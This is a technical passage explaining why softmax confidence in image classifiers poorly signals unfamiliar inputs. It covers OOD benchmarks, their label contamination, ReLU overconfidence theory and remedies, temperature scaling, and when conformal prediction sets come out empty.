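where AUROC_known comes from the images with known objects and AUROC_clean from the rest. If the images with known objects get the same confidence as ordinary test photographs, AUROC_known is 50%. With c = 0.416 for SSB-hard, a perfect detector would then score only 79.2%. Under the same assumption, a published 73.2% would correspond to about 90% on the clean images. That is probably too generous, because a network often has less confidence in an object in the background, but it shows that a large part of the apparent failure on SSB-hard may come from the test set.

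*In or Out?* measured FPR95 with in-distribution images as the positive class. Removing the images with known objects lowered the FPR95 of a vision transformer with MSP by 19.6 percentage points on Places and 25.6 on Species, and lowered it even more for the better detectors.

To replace the contaminated sets, the same researchers built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image. The best detector they found combined a vision transformer with a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It still accepted 84% of the doughnuts as familiar, often confusing them with bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions.

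MSP also did well in tests on simple synthetic images. With a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, it rejected every plain black, white and grey image. The feature-distance score accepted all of them on both ConvNeXt versions. A score that works better on natural photographs may therefore work worse on artificial images such as sprites, which have large flat areas.

Researchers still use the contaminated sets. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) both include Places and Textures among their test sets.

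### Better classifiers tend to be better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that networks that classified their known classes more accurately also tended to be better at separating them from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar images. Across several small datasets and three detection methods, including MSP, the correlation between classification accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

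Part of that correlation may come from the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and may also be easy to tell from unfamiliar digits. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by comparing different networks on the same data. The correlation was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes close in meaning to the known ones (SSB-hard) and 0.63 for more distant classes (SSB-easy). Among ResNets of different sizes, it was 1.00 and 0.99. The contamination in these two sets may have weakened the correlation by penalising networks that recognised the known objects in them.

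Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques, and used the largest logit as the score instead of the MSP. This simple method beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. *In or Out?* also supports the link between a classifier's accuracy and how well it separates unfamiliar images. Across a large set of networks, the average FPR95 for MSP on NINCO's classes tended to fall as accuracy rose.

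The theoretical explanation is weaker than the evidence. Vaze and colleagues argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and that low confidence should then indicate a new class. But Guo and colleagues found networks that were accurate yet overconfident, and even a well-calibrated network need not have low confidence on images with no correct label.

More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar images, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, that classified about 81% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. They expected the transformers to detect unfamiliar images better but found no noticeable improvement. They suggest this is because most detection scores were designed for convolutional networks.

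### Transformers and image-text models

How a network is trained seems to matter more than whether it is a transformer. Many recent networks are pretrained on a larger collection of images before training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *In or Out?* reports that pretrained networks did better with MSP than others of similar accuracy, and that their advantage was larger with scores that use the features directly. The type of pretraining also mattered, as some of the most accurate networks in the survey were surprisingly poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues got consistently better results with DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, than with an ordinary supervised transformer of the same size.

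Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with captions. CLIP applies softmax to an image's similarities with the class names, so it also has a maximum softmax probability (MSP). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CLIP was substantially better than the supervised transformer on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. *In or Out?* found CLIP worse than ImageNet classifiers on NINCO.

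A newer approach adds names of things outside the known list and flags images that match those names better than the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a method of this kind reached an AUROC of 96.74% on Textures and 84.16% on NINCO, compared with 87.21% and 82.05% for the 2025 ResNet-50 with plain MSP. Both the model and the score differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the other results. Newer methods have closed most of the gap on Textures but very little of it on NINCO.

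The hardest recent test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They kept 655 whose subject they could identify as something outside those classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels "electric ray". They tried 21 scores, including MSP, on each of eight supervised networks. With the best score for each network, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to 80.2% for ResNet-50. MSP can't have beaten the best score, so with ResNet-50 it must have accepted at least 80.2% of these images as familiar. Even with image-text models, no combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51%.

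These 655 images had already fooled human annotators, and more than half show a close relative of the class in their original label, so the rates don't apply to unfamiliar images in general. Current networks do better on NINCO. For EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer, the best FPR95 was lower by a factor of 3.8 on NINCO, but that still means accepting about a fifth of the unfamiliar images, which is a lot. Rozumnyi and colleagues also chose the best of the 21 scores after seeing the results.

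### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

Most of these benchmarks use ordinary test photographs as the familiar images, so they leave out covariate-shifted images like the beagle sprite. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the ImageNet test that adds such images to the familiar set. The added images come from ImageNet-C, which includes blur and noise; ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs.

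When altered images were added to the familiar set, the AUROC of MSP with ResNet-50 fell from 76.02% to 60.79% against near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% against far-OOD images. The familiar set still includes 45,000 ordinary photographs, so the AUROC for the altered images alone must be even lower. A low MSP on a sprite is therefore weak evidence that it shows something new, because a beagle drawn in pixels could easily get a low MSP too. But accuracy also fell with the altered images included, from 76.18% to 54.35%. Some of the familiar images that a cut-off would reject are ones the network would have labelled wrongly, and rejecting those is useful even though they aren't novel.

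## Why softmax outputs do not register novelty

Several mathematical arguments, each with its own assumptions, explain why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image. One of them, a theorem about ReLU networks, doesn't strictly apply to images with ordinary pixel values, although people often cite it as the reason for overconfidence in general.

### Softmax keeps only the differences between logits

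Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_k))

where the sum runs over all classes j other than k. The logits now appear only as differences, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10) both give the first class an output of 0.9999. If the overall level of the logits carries information about novelty, softmax discards it.

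The free energy keeps that level. It is minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits:

F(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

For the two examples it is about −10 and −20, a difference of 10. Lower values are supposed to mean greater familiarity. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, set out the reasoning before using the free energy to reweight conformal scores. They treat exp(z_k) as an unnormalised joint probability of the image and label k. The softmax output is then the conditional probability of the label, and the sum of the exponentials is an unnormalised probability of the image itself. Dividing that sum by its total over all possible images, Z, gives a density:

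p(x) = exp(−F(x)) / Z

The MSP and the free energy are related by log MSP = z_max + F(x), where z_max is the largest logit. For logits (10, 0, 0) this gives 10 − 10.00009, and for (20, 10, 10) it gives 20 − 20.00009. Both equal −0.00009, because adding 10 to every logit raises z_max by 10 and lowers F(x) by 10.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues illustrate this with two CIFAR-100 images and a 56-layer ResNet. The network classified the first image with a confidence of 1.0 and ranked its true label first. Its confidence on the second was 0.998, but it ranked the true label 27th. The negative free energies were much further apart, at 32.49 and 14.08. Because both images come from CIFAR-100, the example shows difficulty rather than novelty. The MSP also puts the two images in the right order, though by only 0.002, and the AUROC depends only on order.

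The argument for free energy also has a gap. The training loss depends only on the softmax outputs, which stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, so training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. If we add 100 times a picture's average brightness to all of a trained network's logits, the labels, confidences and training loss don't change, but the free energy now mostly measures brightness. The density in the formula is implied by the logits and need not resemble the real distribution of images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that free energy tracks novelty as defined by this implied density, which is almost true by definition. Whether it tracks real novelty is an empirical question about what networks happen to learn.

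### A rare image can have a near-certain label

Suppose the network were perfect and its softmax outputs equalled the true probabilities p(y|x). By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

where p(x|y) is the density of image x among images of class y, p(y) is the frequency of the class, and p(x) is the density of x among all images. Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how rare the image is.

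With two equally common classes and made-up densities, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Image | p(x given jellyfish) | p(x given beagle) | p(x) | p(jellyfish given x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical photograph | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 |
| Sprite | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.999 |

The sprite is 10²⁷ times rarer than the photograph, but both are a thousand times more likely under "jellyfish" than under "beagle", so a perfect classifier gives both of them 0.999. The output answers the question of which class the image belongs to, given that it belongs to one of them. (A method that models p(x|y) directly can keep the information about rarity.)

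This argument requires no flaw in the network, but it shows only that novelty need not lower confidence. A rare image could also have the same density under both classes and get a confidence of 0.5. If the training source never produces pictures like the sprite, p(x) is 0 and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The network then has no correct softmax output to learn, and its confidence depends on how it extrapolates.

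### ReLU networks along a ray

The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about extrapolation. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise returns 0, so for any given picture each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. All the layers then collapse into one affine function per class:

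z_k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the list of pixel values, v_k is a list of weights of the same length, and a_k is a constant. The network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and v_k and a_k are fixed within each region but can differ between regions. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a number α > 0 such that the network has a confidence of at least 1 − ε on αx. As α grows, the confidence tends to 1. The proof follows the ray from the origin through x:

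1. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because a convex region would contain everything in between. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, a straight line in α with slope v_k · x.
3. One class has the steepest slope. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so each term exp(z_j − z_k) in the softmax formula shrinks to 0 and the output for that class tends to 1.

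For example, two classes might have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α + 2 in the last region. At α = 1, the second class wins with a confidence of 0.86. At α = 10 they tie, and at α = 50 the first class wins with a confidence of 0.9997. As α grows, the constants matter less, and the class with the larger slope gets the label.

The theorem covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, a linear output layer, and any mix of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with average or max pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

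This behaviour depends on how the logits are computed, as well as on softmax. Hein and colleagues also consider radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training image x_l. Far from every training image, these terms and therefore the logits are close to 0, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. The outputs are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training image is at least (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. In 2018 they wrote that getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

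### Why the theorem doesn't cover sprites

Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying a picture by a large α makes its pixels brighter than white. If a sprite contains a white pixel, any α above 1 pushes that pixel out of range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

Their experiment with scaled and clipped noise comes closest to a version of the theorem for valid images. Ordinary networks almost always labelled this noise with high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor α needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. At that factor, about 88% of the colour values exceed 1 and clip to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with coloured specks. The theorem doesn't imply that networks must be confident on such pictures.

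The theorem also does not cover many newer networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each picture, keeps the logits bounded and so prevents this. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 use layer normalisation, yet evolved noise easily fooled ViT-B/16. A bounded gap can still be large enough to produce high confidence. If the top logit exceeds each of 999 others by 15, the confidence is 0.9997.

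### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes the training objective. Half of each training batch consists of blurred noise images. For each of these, the procedure searches among images that differ by at most 0.3 in any pixel value, finds one on which the network is very confident, and adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. They call this adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Training on the noise images alone didn't protect the CIFAR networks against such a search. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network on several kinds of images.

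| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Noise, after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The remedy barely changed accuracy, with the error rate falling slightly on CIFAR-10 and rising by at most 0.27 percentage points on the other three datasets. It worked very well on noise and house numbers but did nothing for photographs of unfamiliar objects. The digit network's average confidence also fell unevenly, from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Hein and colleagues found it harder to reduce confidence on images with a structure similar to the training images.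 Sprites have flat areas and hard edges that neither blurred noise nor photographs have, so the remedy may or may not reduce confidence on them.

The theorem still applies after this training. The median factor α needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network and stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network. The digit network needed a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵.

### An extra class with a faster-growing logit

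Adding a "something else" class doesn't escape the theorem either if its logit is an ordinary one. Its slope along a ray is then just one more slope, and a known class may well have a steeper one. Rashid and colleagues therefore gave the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others:

z_(K+1) = w · h(x)² + b

where h(x) is the list of the picture's features, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in w are positive. Suppose there is a single feature h, a known class has the logit 3h, and the extra class has the logit 0.1h² − 5. At h = 5 the known class leads by 15 to −2.5, but at h = 40 the extra class leads by 155 to 120. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this logit no known class can reach a confidence that tends to 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks, under conditions like those of the original theorem, they also prove that the extra class eventually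 wins along almost every ray.

The squared logit must be trained on examples, so Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images to train the extra class. They then tested the networks on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. Ordinary networks classified at least 99.4% of these inputs as familiar, while the networks with the squared logit classified none of them as familiar.

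However, the squared logit made little difference on valid images. The next table gives the FPR95 averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, two of them noise. The middle column is for an extra class with an ordinary logit, also trained on unfamiliar images.

| Training data | No extra class | Ordinary extra class | Extra class with squared logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 10.9% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
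| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 70.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| House numbers | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

Both kinds of extra class did far better than no extra class, and the differences between the two kinds are mostly within the error bars, so the improvement must come mainly from the unfamiliar training images rather than the guarantee. None of the test sets contained pixel art.

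### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

It is surprising that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects unfamiliar images at all, since softmax discards the level of the logits and a perfect classifier may give a rare image a near-certain label. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigate why it does in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. In the studies they collected, softmax confidence had an AUROC of roughly 75% to 99%, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar images typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

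Their explanation concerns the last layer. Leaving out the constants, which tend to be small, the logit for class k is

z_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k

where |w_k| is the length of the class's weight vector, |h| is the length of the feature vector and θ_k is the angle between the two. In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this arrangement minimises the training loss.

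The earlier layers act as a filter for patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar picture tends to contain fewer of these patterns, which makes |h| smaller, and to combine them in unusual ways, so that the features point less clearly towards any one class. With evenly spread weight vectors, both effects lower the confidence. Pearce and colleagues summarise this in an approximate formula, which for weight vectors of length 1 is

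MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|h| (m + 1/(K − 1))))

where m is the cosine of the angle between the features and the nearest weight vector. With 10 classes, |h| = 10 and m = 0.9, the confidence is 0.9996. With |h| = 5 and m = 0.5, it is 0.70. This doesn't contradict shift invariance. Smaller features shrink the differences between the logits as well as their level, and softmax does respond to the differences.

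Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of handwritten digit and tested them against pictures of clothing. They froze the last layer's weight vectors in various arrangements in some networks and let them adjust during training in others. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely adjusting weight vectors had a high AUROC. In the second, they gave a network trained on digits more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9×9 pixels and looked at the five it most confidently classified as each digit. These patterns were noisy, but all had features reminiscent of the digit.

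On this account, the two-dimensional diagrams often used to illustrate overconfidence are misleading. In a plane, the obvious way to get far from the training data is to make the coordinates larger, which is the case the ReLU theorem covers. A two-input network also has no patterns to filter for. Pearce and colleagues question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. Their finding that unfamiliar images tend to have small features may also explain why the squared logit added so little on valid images, since the squared logit dominates when features are very large.

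### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

The filter fails when an unfamiliar picture happens to produce the features of a known class. For example, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and then showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently labelled the digits as ankle boots with high confidence, because their features fell in the same place as those of the boots.

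Some different pictures must share the same features, because ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour picture to 2,048 features. If a sprite and a photograph of a jellyfish have identical features, they also have identical logits, softmax outputs and free energies. No score computed from the features alone can distinguish them, however well it estimates p(x).

To estimate how much of the failure comes from overlap, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets, used the other four as unfamiliar images, and compared two scores. The first was the entropy of the softmax outputs, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is high when the outputs are spread over many classes. It does slightly better than the MSP. The second was an estimate of how densely the training images' features lie around those of the new image. A low density flags images whose features lie away from the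 training data, even if their softmax confidence is high. They counted any shortfall that remained with the density score as overlap.

| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Shortfall that counts as overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 10.7 |
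| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 7.4 |

On average, overlap accounts for 7.4 percentage points of lost AUROC. The density score recovers another 4.2 points, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to overconfident extrapolation and to familiar images that are ambiguous between classes. But overlap is the larger problem only for the three sets of colour photographs, and is the smaller one for digits and clothing. The method may overstate overlap, because any inaccuracy in the density estimate counts towards it.

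Pretraining almost eliminated the overlap when Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet on each of five specialised datasets, such as satellite images, pets and flowers. The average AUROC was 99.0% with the MSP and 100.0%, after rounding, with feature density. But flowers are easy to tell from satellite images, and pretrained networks do much worse on close relatives of ImageNet classes, which suggests that pretraining doesn't remove overlap in general.

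### What temperature scaling can't add

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by T, produces outputs that depend only on the old ones:

p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

Temperature scaling can't restore the level of the logits, which is already missing from the original softmax outputs. With T = 2, logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10) both give the first class 0.987. Anyone who knows T can recover the original outputs from the scaled ones, so temperature scaling neither adds nor removes information about p(x). The ReLU theorem also still applies, because dividing every slope by T doesn't change which class has the steepest slope.

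The user fits T on familiar photographs alone, so unfamiliar images do not affect its value. If the network is overconfident on these photographs, T is above 1 and confidence falls on every image, including a sprite. If the network is underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found for ConvNeXt, T is below 1 and the confidence on the sprite rises. Suppose the network gives the sprite 0.93 for "jellyfish" and almost all the remaining 0.07 to one other class. With T = 0.8, the calibrated confidence in "jellyfish" is 0.96.

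Changing T can still affect how well the MSP detects unfamiliar images, because it can change how images rank by MSP. For example, two images may both have an MSP of 0.6 at T = 1 in a classifier with 101 classes. For one image, almost all the remaining 0.4 is on a single class, while for the other it is spread evenly over the other 100 classes. At T = 2, their MSPs are 0.55 and 0.11. If unfamiliar images tend to have the more even spread, a higher temperature helps to detect them by making the MSP depend more on the smaller softmax outputs, which were already available at T = 1.

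## When a conformal prediction set is empty

A prediction set is empty when every label scores above the threshold q̂. With LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS, the four scores built from softmax outputs, the label with the largest softmax output always has the lowest score, so the set is empty whenever that label scores above q̂. This happens with LAC when the classifier's confidence is low, and with the other three when it is high.

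### LAC sets are empty when confidence is low

A LAC set holds every label with a softmax output of at least t = 1 − q̂, so it is empty exactly when the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is below this cut-off:

MSP < t

Flagging an image when its LAC set is empty is therefore the same as using Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP detector with a particular cut-off. Unfamiliar images do not affect the choice of t.

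Suppose a classifier's only classes are jellyfish, beagle and violin. It gives two sprites of invented creatures softmax outputs of (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) and (0.55, 0.30, 0.15).

| Cut-off t | First sprite | Second sprite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | {jellyfish} | empty |
| 0.12 | {jellyfish} | {jellyfish, beagle, violin} |

No known label is right for either sprite, so a user would want all four sets to be empty, but only one is. The second sprite's set goes from no labels to all three when the cut-off drops. Someone who reads an empty set as "new" and a large set as "ambiguous" would call this sprite new at the higher cut-off and ambiguous at the lower one, even though the softmax outputs are the same.

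*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) defines an image's credibility as the smallest α at which its prediction set is empty. For LAC, one counts the calibration photographs whose true label has a softmax output no larger than the new image's MSP, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. In the toy calibration, which has nine photographs, an image with an MSP of 0.55 has a credibility of 3/10, and one with an MSP of 0.93 has a credibility of 8/10. The confident sprite's set would be empty only if the user tolerated missing 80% of true labels.

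An image's LAC credibility depends only on its MSP and never falls as the MSP rises. Credibility therefore ranks images in the same order as the MSP does, apart from ties, and can't separate familiar from unfamiliar images any better.

### An empty set is always a miss

A familiar photograph has a true label, and an empty set can't contain it. For familiar images, then,

P(C(X) is empty) ≤ P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α

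The probability of an empty set is at most α for every nonconformity score. Like the coverage guarantee, this bound holds on average over draws of the calibration set, so the probability may slightly exceed α for a particular calibration set.

The share of sets that are empty can come close to its limit, α. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) reports that LAC sets for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 contained 0.91 labels on average at α = 0.1. Every non-empty set contains at least one label, so at least 9% of the sets were empty. The network labelled 94.6% of the photographs correctly, so at least 3.6% of all the photographs got an empty set even though the network's top label was right.

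Those empty sets use up most of the tolerated misses, so at most about 1% of all sets are non-empty and wrong.

LAC rarely produces empty sets on ImageNet. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated LAC for a ResNet-152 at α = 0.1 and sorted 20,000 test photographs by the rank of the true label. Coverage rounded to 100% for the 15,668 photographs whose true label ranked first. A set for one of these photographs misses the true label only if it is empty, so at most about half a percent of these sets were empty. Most of the misses came from photographs whose true label ranked lower, and the sets for those photographs contained between two and three labels on average.

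### Accuracy limits the cut-off

The difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet follows from a limit on t. If t is above 1/2, a LAC set has at most one label, because two softmax outputs above 1/2 would sum to more than 1. (In general a LAC set has at most 1/t labels, so a cut-off of 0.12 allows eight.)

A one-label LAC set always holds the network's first choice. Coverage then can't exceed accuracy, and a target above the network's accuracy forces t down to 1/2 or lower. The argument is exact for the calibration set:

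1. LAC sets t so that at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n calibration photographs have a true label with an output of at least t.
2. If t is above 1/2, each of those true labels has more than half the total, so the network labelled each of those photographs correctly.
3. The network's accuracy on the calibration set is then at least 1 − α.

ResNet-152 labels 78.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If a prediction set includes every label with a softmax probability of at least t, then a t above 1/2 allows at most one label per set, and the sets can't contain the correct label more than 78.3% of the time. A coverage target of 90% therefore requires a t of 1/2 or lower, so every unfamiliar image with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 1/2 gets at least one label. An accuracy of 95% would allow a higher t but wouldn't ensure it, because a network can rank the correct label first and still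 give it a probability below 1/2.

A user could raise the cut-off t by tolerating more misses. At α = 0.3, the accuracy of ResNet-152 no longer rules out a t above 1/2, but the sets may then miss the true label of nearly a third of familiar photographs.

### Non-empty sets and FPR95

At α = 0.05, the share of unfamiliar images with a non-empty LAC set is at least the FPR95 of MSP, up to sampling error. FPR95 uses the largest cut-off c for which 95% of familiar images have an MSP of at least c. LAC uses the largest cut-off t for which 95% of familiar images have a softmax output of at least t for their true label.

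The true label's output is never larger than the MSP, so an image whose true label reaches t also has an MSP of at least t. At least 95% of familiar images therefore have an MSP of at least t, which means t is no higher than c. As a result, every unfamiliar image that passes the FPR95 cut-off also reaches t and gets at least one label. The sampling error arises because t and c come from finite and usually different sets of photographs.

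The 20 photographs and four sprites used earlier to explain FPR95 show how the two cut-offs can differ. The MSP cut-off c was 0.42, and three of the four sprites reached it. With the same photographs as the calibration set and α = 0.05, the conformal rule uses the 20th smallest of the 20 scores, which is the largest, so t is the lowest output for any true label. If the network labelled all 20 photographs correctly, t is 0.30 and the same three sprites get a label. But suppose it mislabelled the photograph with an MSP of 0.85 and gave the true label only 0.10. Then t is 0.10 and all four sprites get a label, including the one that the MSP cut-off would have caught.

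On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, MSP with ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of at least 80.2%, so LAC at α = 0.05 would leave at most about a fifth of the sets empty. Someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images has no reason to use LAC's cut-off.

### Ambiguous images lose their labels first

Hechtlinger and colleagues object that methods like LAC, which put a cut-off on p(y|x), are most likely to return an empty set where all k labels have probability 1/k. They argue that the set for such an image should contain every label. With three equally likely labels, LAC returns all three at a cut-off of 0.33 and none at 0.34. If the network gives a photograph of a terrier a probability of 0.2 for each of five breeds, LAC returns an empty set at the toy cut-off of 0.45, even though the network has narrowed 1,000 classes down to five.

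Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, make the related criticism that a single cut-off treats easy images, where one label has a probability near 1, the same way as hard ones, where all the probabilities are small. In a simulation with ten classes, they gave this method the true probabilities, and its coverage in the part of the data where it did worst was still significantly below the 90% target. Better probabilities alone therefore don't solve the problem.

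A flat softmax output can also come from an image with no recognisable content, such as the random noise that Inception-v4 classified with very low confidence. An empty LAC set would be right for such an image, but LAC can't distinguish an image that fits five classes equally well from one that fits none.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set from a two-class classifier as a novelty rejection, meaning that the image lies where there was little or no training data. They interpret a two-label set as an ambiguity rejection, which usually means that the image lies near the boundary between the classes. This interpretation doesn't work for LAC. With two classes the MSP is at least 1/2, so an empty set requires t to be above 1/2, while a two-label set requires t to be at most 1/2, and the same calibrated classifier can never return both. An image with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49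 lies near the boundary, but it gets an empty set at t = 0.6 and a two-label set at t = 0.4.

The error guarantees don't depend on the choice of score, so another score might justify reading an empty set as a sign of novelty. LAC's rule for empty sets is Chow's rule, which dates to work published in 1957 and avoids errors by rejecting an input when its largest class probability is below a threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe it as the optimal form of rejection, but its optimality depends on the true class probabilities, which don't exist for a sprite outside the label list.

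### APS sets can be empty when confidence is high

Romano and colleagues designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to give hard images larger sets. The method adds up softmax outputs from the most probable label downwards. In the version without randomisation, the score of the label at rank r is

s(x, y) = p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(r)

where p_(1) is the largest softmax output, p_(2) the second largest, and so on. The top label's score is p_(1), which is the MSP itself. The set {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂} is therefore empty when

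MSP > q̂

This reverses LAC's condition, so the two sprites swap results. With q̂ = 0.90, the first sprite's set is empty because its lowest score is 0.93. The second sprite's scores are 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00, so its set is {jellyfish, beagle}. The empty set is correct for the first sprite, but a sharp photograph of a beagle with an MSP of 0.99 would also get an empty set.

The limit of α still applies, so at most 10% of familiar photographs can have an empty set at α = 0.1. The ones that do are those on which the network is most confident. Unfamiliar images usually have lower confidence than familiar ones, and when they do, a smaller share of them exceeds q̂. An empty set from this version of APS would then be worse than random as a sign of novelty, because familiar photographs would produce it more often.

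### Randomised APS, RAPS and SAPS

The original APS also uses a random number, because adding or removing a whole label often changes the coverage too much to reach exactly 90% for a particular image. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a set of k − 1 labels would have 89% coverage and a set of k labels 91%. Choosing between the two sets with equal probability gives 90%.

For each image, the method draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and counts only the fraction u of a label's own softmax output. Two later scores do the same. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS; Angelopoulos and colleagues) add a penalty λ for every rank beyond k_reg, because the small outputs of low-ranked labels are unreliable and make APS sets too large. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) goes further with sorted adaptive prediction sets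 (SAPS), which replace every output except the largest with a constant λ.

| Method | Score of the top label | Score of the label at rank r, for r of 2 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APS | u × p_(1) | p_(1) + … + p_(r−1) + u × p_(r) |
| RAPS, with k_reg of 1 or more | u × p_(1) | APS score + λ × max(0, r − k_reg) |
| SAPS | u × p_(1) | p_(1) + (r − 2 + u) × λ |

The top label has the same score in all three, so the set is empty when u × MSP > q̂. If the MSP is at most q̂, this can't happen. Otherwise it happens with probability

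1 − q̂ / MSP

With q̂ = 0.95 and an MSP of 0.99, the probability of an empty set is 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the largest probability is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the set is empty one time in six.

The MSP can't exceed 1, so no image has more than a 1 − q̂ chance of an empty set. With q̂ = 0.95, at most about 5% of any large collection of images will get an empty set, whatever the images show. Rerunning the method with new random numbers will also change which images get one.

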